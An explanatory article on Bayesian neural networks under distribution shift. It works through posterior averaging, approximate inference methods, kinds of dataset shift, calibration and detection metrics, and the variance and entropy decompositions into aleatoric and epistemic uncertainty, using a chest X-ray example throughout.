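# Bayesian neural networks under distribution shift: does separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty make them more robust?

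## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what does it mean to be robust to shift?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The output depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, and there can be many millions of them. Ordinary training finds one value for each weight, which gives a point-estimate network. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights, so many settings of the weights contribute to each prediction, in proportion to how plausible each setting is given the training data.

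David MacKay and Radford Neal did much of the founding work in the 1990s. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) recall in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that Bayesian methods were then the state of the art for neural networks. Networks later became too large for those methods, and most research since has gone into approximations that need less computation.

BNNs appeal to people partly because they can separate uncertainty due to noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) from uncertainty about which model is right (epistemic uncertainty). Advocates often add that this makes BNNs more robust under distribution shift, meaning any difference between the training data and the data a network receives in use. That claim needs clarifying because most networks called "Bayesian" only approximate the definition above, and people use "robust" to mean at least three different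 things.

### Training as a search for one setting

Take a network that reads chest X-rays and outputs the probability of pneumonia. Hospital A supplies the training data $D$, which consists of $N$ images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with their diagnoses $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Write $w$ for the full list of weights and $p(y \mid x, w)$ for the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to diagnosis $y$ on image $x$. Training searches for the $w$ that makes the following loss as small as possible:

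$$L(w) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, w) + r(w)$$

The sum is large when the network gave low probability to the correct diagnoses. The second term, $r(w)$, penalizes extreme weights. The most common penalty is weight decay, which is a constant times the sum of the squared weights.

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes a Bayesian interpretation of this recipe. The penalty is $r(w) = -\log p(w)$, where $p(w)$ is the prior, a distribution over weights that expresses what is plausible before seeing the data. Weight decay then corresponds to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centred on zero, and a stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower bell. The weights that minimise the loss have the highest probability density once prior and data are combined. Statisticians call them the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, which is roughly what standard training with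 weight decay finds.

### From one setting to an average over many

Bayes' rule gives the whole distribution of which the MAP solution is only the peak:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that weights $w$ give to all the training diagnoses together. The evidence $p(D)$ is a single number that makes the posterior add up to one. To predict the diagnosis $y$ for a new image $x$, a BNN averages over the posterior:

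$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This is the Bayesian model average. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue that this averaging, more than the prior, distinguishes a Bayesian method. They regard ordinary training as the crudest possible approximation to the average, because it puts the entire posterior on a single setting of the weights. Maddox and colleagues go further and deny that finding the MAP solution is Bayesian inference, since only one setting of the weights is used to make the prediction.

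Averaging over weight settings matters when the settings disagree. Suppose only three settings have nonzero posterior probability, with values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On an X-ray much like the training images, they give pneumonia probabilities of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, so averaging changes almost nothing. On an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner, they give 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10. The weighted average is now 0.675, while a network that uses only the most probable setting still outputs 0.95. This example assumes that the settings disagree about the unfamiliar image, which the formula does not guarantee.

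Wilson and Izmailov think such disagreement is common in modern networks, because the data leave so many weights undetermined that very different settings fit about equally well. They also point out that most of the probability in a posterior may lie away from its peak. A tall, narrow peak may hold less probability than a broad plateau, which has an enormous volume in a space with millions of dimensions.

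The lecture slides *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* give a short argument that model averaging is the best policy. It assumes that some setting of the weights generated the data, and that the distribution over weights expresses one's beliefs about which setting it was. We measure the distance of a candidate prediction $q$ from the truth by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Since the truth is unknown, we average this distance over those beliefs. The result equals the cross-entropy between the model average and $q$, minus a term that does not depend on $q$. This cross-entropy is smallest when $q$ equals the model average, so the model average is the best prediction.

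Both assumptions can fail. Probably no setting of a network's weights matches the world exactly, and practitioners mostly choose priors for convenience. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, warn that even an exact model average does not guarantee robustness when the model is wrong about a new domain. This is because the only data in the formulas are $D$, which come from Hospital A.

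### Approximating the average

Nobody computes the model average exactly for a network of useful size. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) explain in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that there are too many weights and that the function a network computes cannot be integrated analytically. Even trying just two values for each weight in a million-weight network would require evaluating $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ settings.

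What everybody does instead is draw a modest number $M$ of weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_M$ and average their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

Errors arise either because $M$ is too small or because the settings come from a distribution other than the posterior. The second problem is much harder, and the main methods differ in how they deal with it.

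Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to sampling the true posterior. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, pictures a frictionless puck sliding over a surface whose height is minus the log of the probability density, so that plausible weight settings lie on low ground. The algorithm gives the puck a random push, follows it in small steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position to correct for the errors the steps introduce. Only differences in height matter, so the unknown $p(D)$ drops out. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that a single sample for a modern network can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. HMC is also guaranteed to reach the true posterior only in the limit of an endless run.

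Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. One picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, usually a separate Gaussian for each weight (the "mean-field" choice), and adjusts the means and widths until $q$ is as close as possible to the posterior in KL divergence. Blundell and colleagues showed how to do this with nearly the ordinary training procedure, by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big]$$

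where the first term holds $q$ near the prior and the second, an average over weights drawn from $q$, rewards fit to the data. The method only doubles the number of quantities to learn. But a mean-field Gaussian has one peak and treats the weights as independent, and the true posterior has many peaks and strong dependence among the weights.

This choice is still open in practice. The *probly* (2026) benchmark uses a mean-field Gaussian BNN, averaged over 100 weight samples. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it centres the prior on the weights of an already trained network, which differs considerably from the textbook idea of a prior as a belief held before seeing data.

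The Laplace approximation starts from a trained point-estimate network and fits a Gaussian centred on its weights, the MAP solution. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where the loss curves steeply upwards. The approximate posterior is $\mathcal{N}(w_{\text{MAP}}, H^{-1})$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the MAP solution. The number of entries in $H$ is the square of the number of weights, so Daxberger and colleagues survey ways to shrink it, such as ignoring most of the entries or treating only the last layer as uncertain. One attraction of the method is that it works on a network somebody else has already trained.

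SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian) also produces a Gaussian around one solution, but gets its shape from the training process. Maddox and colleagues continue training from a good solution at a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving instead of settling, and fit a Gaussian to the weights visited along the way. They hope these weights reflect the shape of the posterior, but concede that the supporting theory relies on assumptions that do not hold for deep networks.

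Monte Carlo dropout requires even less computation. It builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep dropout on at prediction time, pass the same input through the network many times and average the outputs. They derive this as variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation when the user fixes the dropout rate in advance, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data.

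A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the unweighted average of their output probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method and recommend five networks by default.

### Whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian model averaging assumes one model in the class is true, and averages over models only because we don't yet know which one. An ensemble combines models into a stronger one than any of them alone, which can help when no single model is true.

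Wilson and Izmailov reject that contrast for this kind of ensemble. The members share one design, and each is roughly a MAP solution, so as data accumulate they should converge on one hypothesis, as a posterior does. More importantly, they say, the aim is to compute the average well, which does not require faithful samples. Two weight settings from the same valley of the loss tend to give nearly the same predictions, so the second adds little. Ensembles collect settings from different valleys, which disagree more. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, reach a similar position by stating the assumption it needs, that a handful of spikes at local MAP solutions can approximate the posterior.

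*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a deep ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense". It proves, under simplifying conditions, that the chance of a member ending in a given valley of the loss surface equals the chance that its random starting point lies on a slope that leads down to that valley, regardless of how much posterior probability the valley holds. If one valley holds 90% of the posterior but random starts divide evenly between two, half the members end up in each, and training more networks does not change that.

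These positions conflict less than they seem to. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for El Niño forecasting, accepts both, treating an ensemble as a rough approximation to the model average that does not converge to the right answer as members are added. The same study notes that, for any set of networks on any data, the averaged prediction never has a higher log loss (minus the log of the probability given to the truth) than its members have on average. For example, if two networks give the true diagnosis probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.20, while the loss of the averaged prediction, 0.5, is 0.69. This guarantee does not depend on Bayesian reasoning, so an ensemble that beats a typical single network is weak evidence for the Bayesian explanation. The result of comparing "Bayesian" with "ordinary" networks may also depend on which group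 includes the ensembles, so it is best to report them separately.

### What can change at a new hospital

Suppose the X-ray network is now used at Hospital B, where images $x$ and diagnoses $y$ follow a joint distribution that can be written as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the relation between image and diagnosis stays the same. For example, Hospital B may have a different scanner or older patients than Hospital A, but the probability of each diagnosis given a particular image is the same at both. The network can still fail at Hospital B because it learned that relation only for the kind of images Hospital A produced.

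Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. For example, Hospital A's radiologists might diagnose pneumonia from the image alone, while Hospital B records it only after a positive laboratory test. The images may look the same at both hospitals, but the correct probability of a pneumonia label for a given image is different.

Under label shift, the class frequencies change, while the typical appearance of each class stays the same. Suppose 5% of the patients at Hospital A had pneumonia, and 30% do at Hospital B, which takes referrals. By Bayes' rule, an image with a 20% probability of pneumonia at Hospital A would have a probability of about 67% if the same image came from Hospital B. Label shift therefore also changes $p(y \mid x)$, but multiplying the odds of pneumonia by the same factor for every image, about 8.1 in this case, corrects all the probabilities.

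The amount of label noise can change too. Hospital A might have used the consensus of three radiologists, while Hospital B uses one hurried reader who records the wrong answer 10% of the time. An image with a 95% chance of a pneumonia label at Hospital A then has only an 86% chance at Hospital B. Strictly, this is a form of concept shift, but it deserves its own name because it changes how predictable the labels are, and so the amount of aleatoric uncertainty. Noise in the images, such as grain from a low-dose scanner, changes the inputs instead, and may also hide detail needed to settle the diagnosis.

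In practice, moving the network between hospitals involves a mix of all of these, along with occasional out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike anything in the training distribution. An extreme example is a knee X-ray sent to the chest network by mistake, for which neither "pneumonia" nor "no pneumonia" is a sensible answer.

### Three meanings of robust

Calling a network robust to such a shift can mean that its accuracy holds up. It can also mean that its probabilities stay calibrated, so that about 70% of the patients given a 70% probability of pneumonia turn out to have it. Or it can mean that its uncertainty rises on inputs it is likely to get wrong, so that a person can step in.

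A network can have any one of these without the others. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and average confidence falls with it, the network may still be well calibrated but is much worse at diagnosis. If it gives 99% confidence to every correct answer and 97% to every wrong one, its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but at 70% accuracy it is badly calibrated. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat calibration as distinct from accuracy, and separately test whether uncertainty rises on data from an unfamiliar source.

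The usual measure for the first meaning is accuracy, the share of inputs for which the label the network rates most probable is correct. Accuracy ignores how confident the network was. It can also make a useless program look good. At Hospital A, a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 95% accurate.

There are two common measures of the quality of predicted probabilities. One is the log-likelihood, the average of $\log p(y_n \mid x_n)$ over the test cases, where higher is better. A correct diagnosis scores −0.11 if the model gave it probability 0.9, −2.30 if it gave 0.1, and −4.61 if it gave 0.01, so confident mistakes lower the average most. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues favour the log-likelihood because it is a proper scoring rule: no predicted probabilities have a better expected score than the true ones. But it depends on how sharp and accurate the predictions are as well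 as how calibrated they are, so a change in log-likelihood alone does not show whether calibration has changed.

Expected calibration error (ECE) tries to isolate that. One sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, the probability given to the predicted label, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N} \,\big|\, \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \,\big|$$

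In this formula, $N$ is the number of test cases, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose 600 of 1,000 X-rays fall in a bin with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other 400 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Zero is the best possible score, but a model can reach it without being useful. If 5% of patients at Hospital A have pneumonia, a program that gives every patient a 5% chance of having it has an ECE of zero but never identifies a case. The ECE also depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

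The third meaning requires a score that should be high when something is wrong, such as the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that this score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A positive case is an unfamiliar input in OOD detection and a wrong prediction in error detection, and a score can do well at one task and poorly at the other. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it doesn't help in choosing the threshold at which to raise an alarm. It is also the same whether one input in two is unfamiliar or one in ten thousand, although at the same threshold the second case produces far more false alarms per real one.

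Accuracy after abstention is closer to what a hospital would care about. Gal and Ghahramani describe passing an input to a human when the network's uncertainty is high. To measure the benefit, one removes the most uncertain cases and computes accuracy on the rest. Suppose the network makes 100 errors on 1,000 X-rays and the hospital refers the 200 most uncertain to a radiologist. If those 200 include 60 of the errors, accuracy on the remaining 800 rises from 90% to 95%. Referring 200 at random would leave it at about 90%. Accuracy after abstention depends on both the network's original accuracy and how well its uncertainty picks out the errors, so a network that scores higher does not necessarily have the better uncertainty estimate.

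## How is a prediction's uncertainty split into two parts?

A BNN can predict a 50% chance of pneumonia from an X-ray for two reasons. Every plausible setting of the weights may output 50%, because about half the training patients with similar images had pneumonia. Or half the plausible settings may output 90% and the other half 10%, because the training data do not determine how likely pneumonia is for such an image. The average is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the individual predictions. One standard formula does this for numerical outcomes and another for class labels. The distinction they try to capture comes from risk analysis and predates both formulas.

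### Origins in risk analysis

"Aleatoric" (engineers prefer "aleatory") comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" comes from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a detector that sometimes raises false alarms. Analysts may not know how often it does so, and they can reduce this epistemic uncertainty by testing the detector. Even if they knew the rate exactly, whether a false alarm will occur today would still be a matter of chance, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

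Risk analysts soon found that the line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the analysis. Hora (1996), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probability elicitation*, classified each uncertainty according to the goals of the assessment. The paper discussed problems such as hazardous waste disposal, where analysts rely on expert judgements about quantities that nobody can measure precisely. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, called an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise.

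Whether uncertainty is called epistemic or aleatoric matters in practice because epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on each other. If engineers are unsure about the quality of a batch of steel, the beams made from it will tend to be strong together or weak together. Similarly, noise in X-ray labels scatters errors at random, but a network that has learned the wrong relation may misread every image from a new scanner in the same way.

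Whether uncertainty in earthquake forecasting is classed as epistemic or aleatoric can depend on the model. In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies panel compared two ways to model earthquakes at a site in the eastern United States. One treats them as random events, equally likely anywhere in a region. The other attributes them to faults whose number, positions and stresses are uncertain. Because little is known about the faults, total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same in both models, but much more of it is epistemic in the fault model.

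Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) brought this view to machine learning in their survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They say the split makes sense only relative to a fixed set of inputs, set of outcomes, class of models and data distribution. For example, some pneumonia patients and some healthy patients may have indistinguishable X-rays but different blood test results. A network given only the X-ray has aleatoric uncertainty about these patients. Adding the blood test to the input removes that uncertainty, but the network then has a more complicated relation to learn, so its epistemic uncertainty tends to increase.

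Hüllermeier and Waegeman also divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. Approximation uncertainty is about which model in the chosen class is best, and model uncertainty is about whether the class contains a good model at all. A posterior over weights represents only approximation uncertainty. They think leaving out model uncertainty is usually tolerable for neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit almost any relation, but only if the other assumptions hold, including that the data keep coming from the same distribution. For example, repeated tosses of a coin can reveal its bias, and a confidence interval can express the remaining uncertainty. If somebody may swap the coin between tosses, that interval no longer describes the uncertainty about the next toss.

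Some researchers, including Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, doubt that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" name coherent quantities. The formulas below are still widely used.

### Splitting the variance of a numerical prediction

Suppose a network estimates a patient's lung capacity in litres from an X-ray $x$. With weights $w$, it outputs a mean $\mu_w(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2_w(x)$, which describe a bell curve of possible values. A BNN's prediction is a mixture of these curves. To sample from it, we draw weights from the posterior and then draw a value $y$ from the curve those weights produce.

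The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For a single weight setting, the average of $y^2$ is $\sigma^2_w(x) + \mu_w(x)^2$. Averaging over the posterior, which $\mathbb{E}_w$ denotes, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma^2_w(x) + \mu_w(x)^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}_w[\mu_w(x)]\big)^2$$

The terms that involve $\mu_w$ are themselves an average square minus a squared average, so they equal the variance of the means. Therefore

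$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma^2_w(x)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big[\mu_w(x)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) use the law of total variance to split a prediction's variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The aleatoric part is the noise that would remain, on average, if we knew the right weights. The epistemic part is how much the mean prediction varies across plausible settings of the weights.

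Suppose three draws from the posterior give means of 1, 2 and 3 litres and variances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The aleatoric part is the average variance, (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5. The means average 2, so the epistemic part is ((1 − 2)² + (2 − 2)² + (3 − 2)²)/3 = 0.667. The total is 1.167, and more than half of it comes from uncertainty about the weights.

These numbers are in squared litres, which are hard to interpret, so Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots. The total standard deviation is then 1.08 litres. However, the two parts no longer add up to the total, because their standard deviations are 0.71 and 0.82 litres, which sum to 1.52.

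The example also treats the three draws as the entire posterior. If they are a small sample from it, dividing by three underestimates the variance of the means on average. The usual correction is to divide by two, which gives 1.0 instead of 0.667. The average shortfall without this correction is 20% with five draws and 2% with fifty.

The formula also ignores the three draws' disagreement about the amount of noise. If all three means were 2, the epistemic part would be zero even if the variances were 0.1, 0.5 and 10. Yet not knowing how noisy the outcome is seems to be epistemic uncertainty too. In *Aleatory and ePistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li describes the same problem with wind loads on buildings. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so there is epistemic uncertainty about the randomness.

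### How a network learns the variance

The formula requires a variance for each input, but the training data contain only one measured lung capacity per X-ray. The standard solution is to give the network a second output and train both outputs with the loss

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\big(y_n - \mu_w(x_n)\big)^2}{2\,\sigma^2_w(x_n)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2_w(x_n)\right]$$

plus the usual weight decay. Apart from a constant, this is the average of minus the log probability that each bell curve gives to the measured value. Kendall and Gal (2017), whose *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* made the method popular for images, credit the idea to work by Nix and Weigend in 1994.

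Raising the variance shrinks the first term and increases the second. Suppose the mean is off by 2 litres for some patient, so the squared error is 4. With a variance of 1, the loss is 2 + 0 = 2. With a variance of 4, it falls to 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, and with a variance of 16 it rises to 0.125 + 1.39 = 1.51. The loss is smallest when the variance equals the squared error. The error on a new patient is unknown, so the best the network can do is output the average squared error for images of that kind. Kendall and Gal train the network to output the logarithm of the variance, which avoids dividing by zero and keeps the variance positive.

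As a side effect, examples with a high predicted variance count for less in training, because their squared errors are divided by a larger number. Kendall and Gal call this "learned loss attenuation" and argue that it makes training more robust to noisy labels. This robustness concerns errors in the training data and does not require a posterior.

But the variance output does not separate noise from other sources of error. If the network is too simple to fit the relation between image and lung capacity, the leftover error raises the predicted variance just as noise would. If the network memorises its training examples, its errors on them are tiny, which pushes the variance towards zero however noisy the measurements are. The "aleatoric" estimate therefore depends on how well the mean fits.

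Kendall and Gal get both parts by combining the two-output network with Monte Carlo dropout. They run each image through the network 50 times, which gives 50 pairs of means and variances. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part and the variance of the means is the epistemic part, as in the law of total variance.

They tested this on tasks that include estimating the distance to each point in a photograph. On Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes, adding the variance output alone cut the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149. Dropout averaging alone cut it to 0.162, and the two together again gave 0.149. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was lowest with dropout averaging alone (3.87) and highest with both (4.08), compared with 3.92 for the ordinary network and 3.93 with the variance output alone. Most of the gain in relative error thus came from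 modelling noise, and adding the epistemic part did not improve accuracy further on this dataset. The 50 passes used for dropout averaging could also make prediction 50 times slower, while the variance output added almost no computation.

Kendall and Gal also removed the most uncertain pixels and measured how precision improved on the rest. A model with only the aleatoric part and a model with only the epistemic part gave very similar precision curves. Kendall and Gal suggest that when a model represents only one kind of uncertainty, its estimate partly makes up for the missing kind.

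### Splitting the entropy of a class prediction

For diagnoses there is no natural variance, because labels such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" are not numbers. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally probable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two equally probable labels have an entropy of $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats. Some researchers, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman, use base-2 logarithms, in which case the same entropy is 1 bit.

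Write $p_w$ for the label probabilities that weights $w$ give to image $x$, and $\bar p = \mathbb{E}_w[p_w]$ for the Bayesian model average. One can measure how much the weight settings disagree by the average KL divergence from their individual predictions to $\bar p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \bar p)\big] = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_y p_w(y)\log p_w(y)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_y p_w(y)\log \bar p(y)\Big]$$

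The first term on the right is minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the second term, $\log \bar p(y)$ does not depend on $w$, so averaging $p_w(y)$ turns it into $\bar p(y)$, and subtracting the term adds $H(\bar p)$. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \bar p)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

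The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the weights, $I(y; w \mid x, D)$. It equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This difference is an average KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all plausible weight settings give the same probabilities.

The two reasons for a 50% prediction now look different. Take two weight draws for each:

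| Probabilities from the two draws | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

In the second row, each draw has an entropy of −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325 nats, so the aleatoric part is 0.325. The remaining 0.368 nats come from disagreement between the draws. A doctor who saw only the total could not tell whether more training data might help with such images.

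Mutual information measures disagreement between predictions, which is not quite the same as ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Both have a 50% chance of heads. For the fair coin, the mutual information is zero. For the unknown coin, the average entropy is exactly 0.5 nats, so the mutual information is 0.193, about half the value for the two confident draws in the table. It is lower because many of the possible biases are close to 50%, so their predictions disagree less, even though we know less about this coin than about one whose bias must be 10% or 90%. Researchers dispute whether a measure of epistemic uncertainty should behave this way.

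With $M$ equally weighted draws, the mutual information cannot exceed $\log M$. The epistemic uncertainty estimated from an ensemble of five networks is therefore at most 1.61 nats, even on a task with 1,000 classes, where total uncertainty can reach 6.91 nats.

### Mutual information as a guide to new data

Mutual information entered this field through active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next inputs for people to label. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to pick the input whose label was expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior the most. Computing this directly is very hard because it involves entropies over all the parameters and requires updating the posterior for every candidate input and every possible label.

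They used the symmetry of mutual information. The information we expect to gain about the weights from seeing the label equals the information we would gain about the label from knowing the weights. The second quantity is the total entropy minus the average entropy, and computing it requires only the label probabilities under the current posterior. The best input to label has an uncertain averaged prediction even though the individual weight settings give confident predictions, which is why they called their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

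Choosing inputs to label by their total entropy instead can waste effort, because it directs people to noisy inputs from which the model has little to learn (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026). If Hospital A has many blurred X-rays that even experts can only guess at, their total entropy stays high no matter how many the radiologists label.

Depeweg and colleagues tested this on numerical predictions, for which a similar split of the entropy holds. They generated 750 points from a wave-shaped curve, with noise that varied along the curve and inputs that clustered in three places. The epistemic estimate was high between the clusters, where data were scarce, and low inside them. The total uncertainty did not show where data were scarce, because noise contributed too much to it.

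They then used each measure to choose new data for 150 rounds. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave a test log-likelihood of −1.79, compared with −1.92 for total uncertainty. On a simulated control problem with more complicated noise, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57. On a third problem, where the two measures rose and fell together, there was almost no difference (−2.04 and −2.06). The split helped most when the noisy regions were different from the regions with little data.

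These networks were small, with two layers of 20 units, and the result depended on how the researchers approximated the posterior. Their preferred approximation produced a split similar to that of HMC, but standard variational inference did not, even though it used the same formula. An exact formula can therefore give wrong numbers when the weight draws do not represent the posterior.

### Putting noise on the logits

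An ordinary classifier can express aleatoric uncertainty by spreading its probability over several labels, but Kendall and Gal wanted one that could also learn to discount unreliable labels, as the two-output network does for numerical outcomes. Their method works on the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

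Instead of one logit per class, the network outputs a mean $f_w(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_w(x)$ for each. One then adds random noise to the logits $T$ times and averages the resulting probabilities:

$$z_t = f_w(x) + \sigma_w(x)\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad p_w(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}(z_t)_y$$

The loss is the negative log of this average probability for the correct label. The noise enters only after the network has computed its outputs, so drawing many samples takes little more computation than a single pass.

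Suppose the mean logits are 5 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. Without noise, the probability of pneumonia is 0.993. If the recorded label is "no pneumonia", the loss is 5.0. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 on each logit lowers the average probability of pneumonia to about 0.86, which cuts the loss to about 2.0. When the label is "pneumonia", the same noise raises the loss from 0.007 to about 0.15. A large $\sigma_w$ therefore lowers the network's loss on the kinds of images whose labels are often wrong, and raises it slightly on other images.

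The procedure so far uses only one weight setting, and all the noise on the logits counts as aleatoric. Repeating it for several weight draws adds the epistemic part. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) gives a variance formula for these nested samples. For each class, the aleatoric part is the variance of the probability within a weight draw, averaged over the draws. The epistemic part is the variance between draws of the average probability.

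"Aleatoric" means something different here than in the entropy formula. The variance formula measures how much the probability varies, not how unpredictable the label is. Suppose every weight draw gives both labels a probability of exactly 0.5, with no noise on the logits. The probabilities never vary, so both parts of the variance are zero, while the entropy formula gives the maximum aleatoric uncertainty of 0.693 nats. Two papers that report "aleatoric uncertainty" for a classifier may therefore be reporting different quantities.

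### What a point-estimate network can report

A point-estimate network makes only one prediction for each input, so there are no other predictions to compare it with, and both formulas always give an epistemic part of zero. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), a study of language tasks on which human annotators disagree, notes this about its single-network baseline. Even a network trained on ten images would get a zero, so the zero does not show that a network has learned all there is to know.

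The network's measure of uncertainty is the entropy of its output or, if it has a variance output, the variance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this measure as capturing aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. More precisely, it is what the aleatoric uncertainty would be if the trained weights were right.

In the earlier scanner example, the three weight settings nearly agreed on the familiar X-ray, so less than 0.001 of its total entropy of 0.20 nats is epistemic. On the image from the unfamiliar scanner, they gave probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10, and the total rises to 0.63 nats, of which 0.37 are aleatoric and 0.26 epistemic. A point-estimate network that uses only the most probable setting gives 0.95 for both images, so its entropy is 0.20 nats for each.

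The aleatoric part also rose in this example, from 0.20 to 0.37, although nothing in the example makes the diagnoses noisier. It rose because the less probable settings happen to give less extreme probabilities for the new image, which the formula counts as noise.

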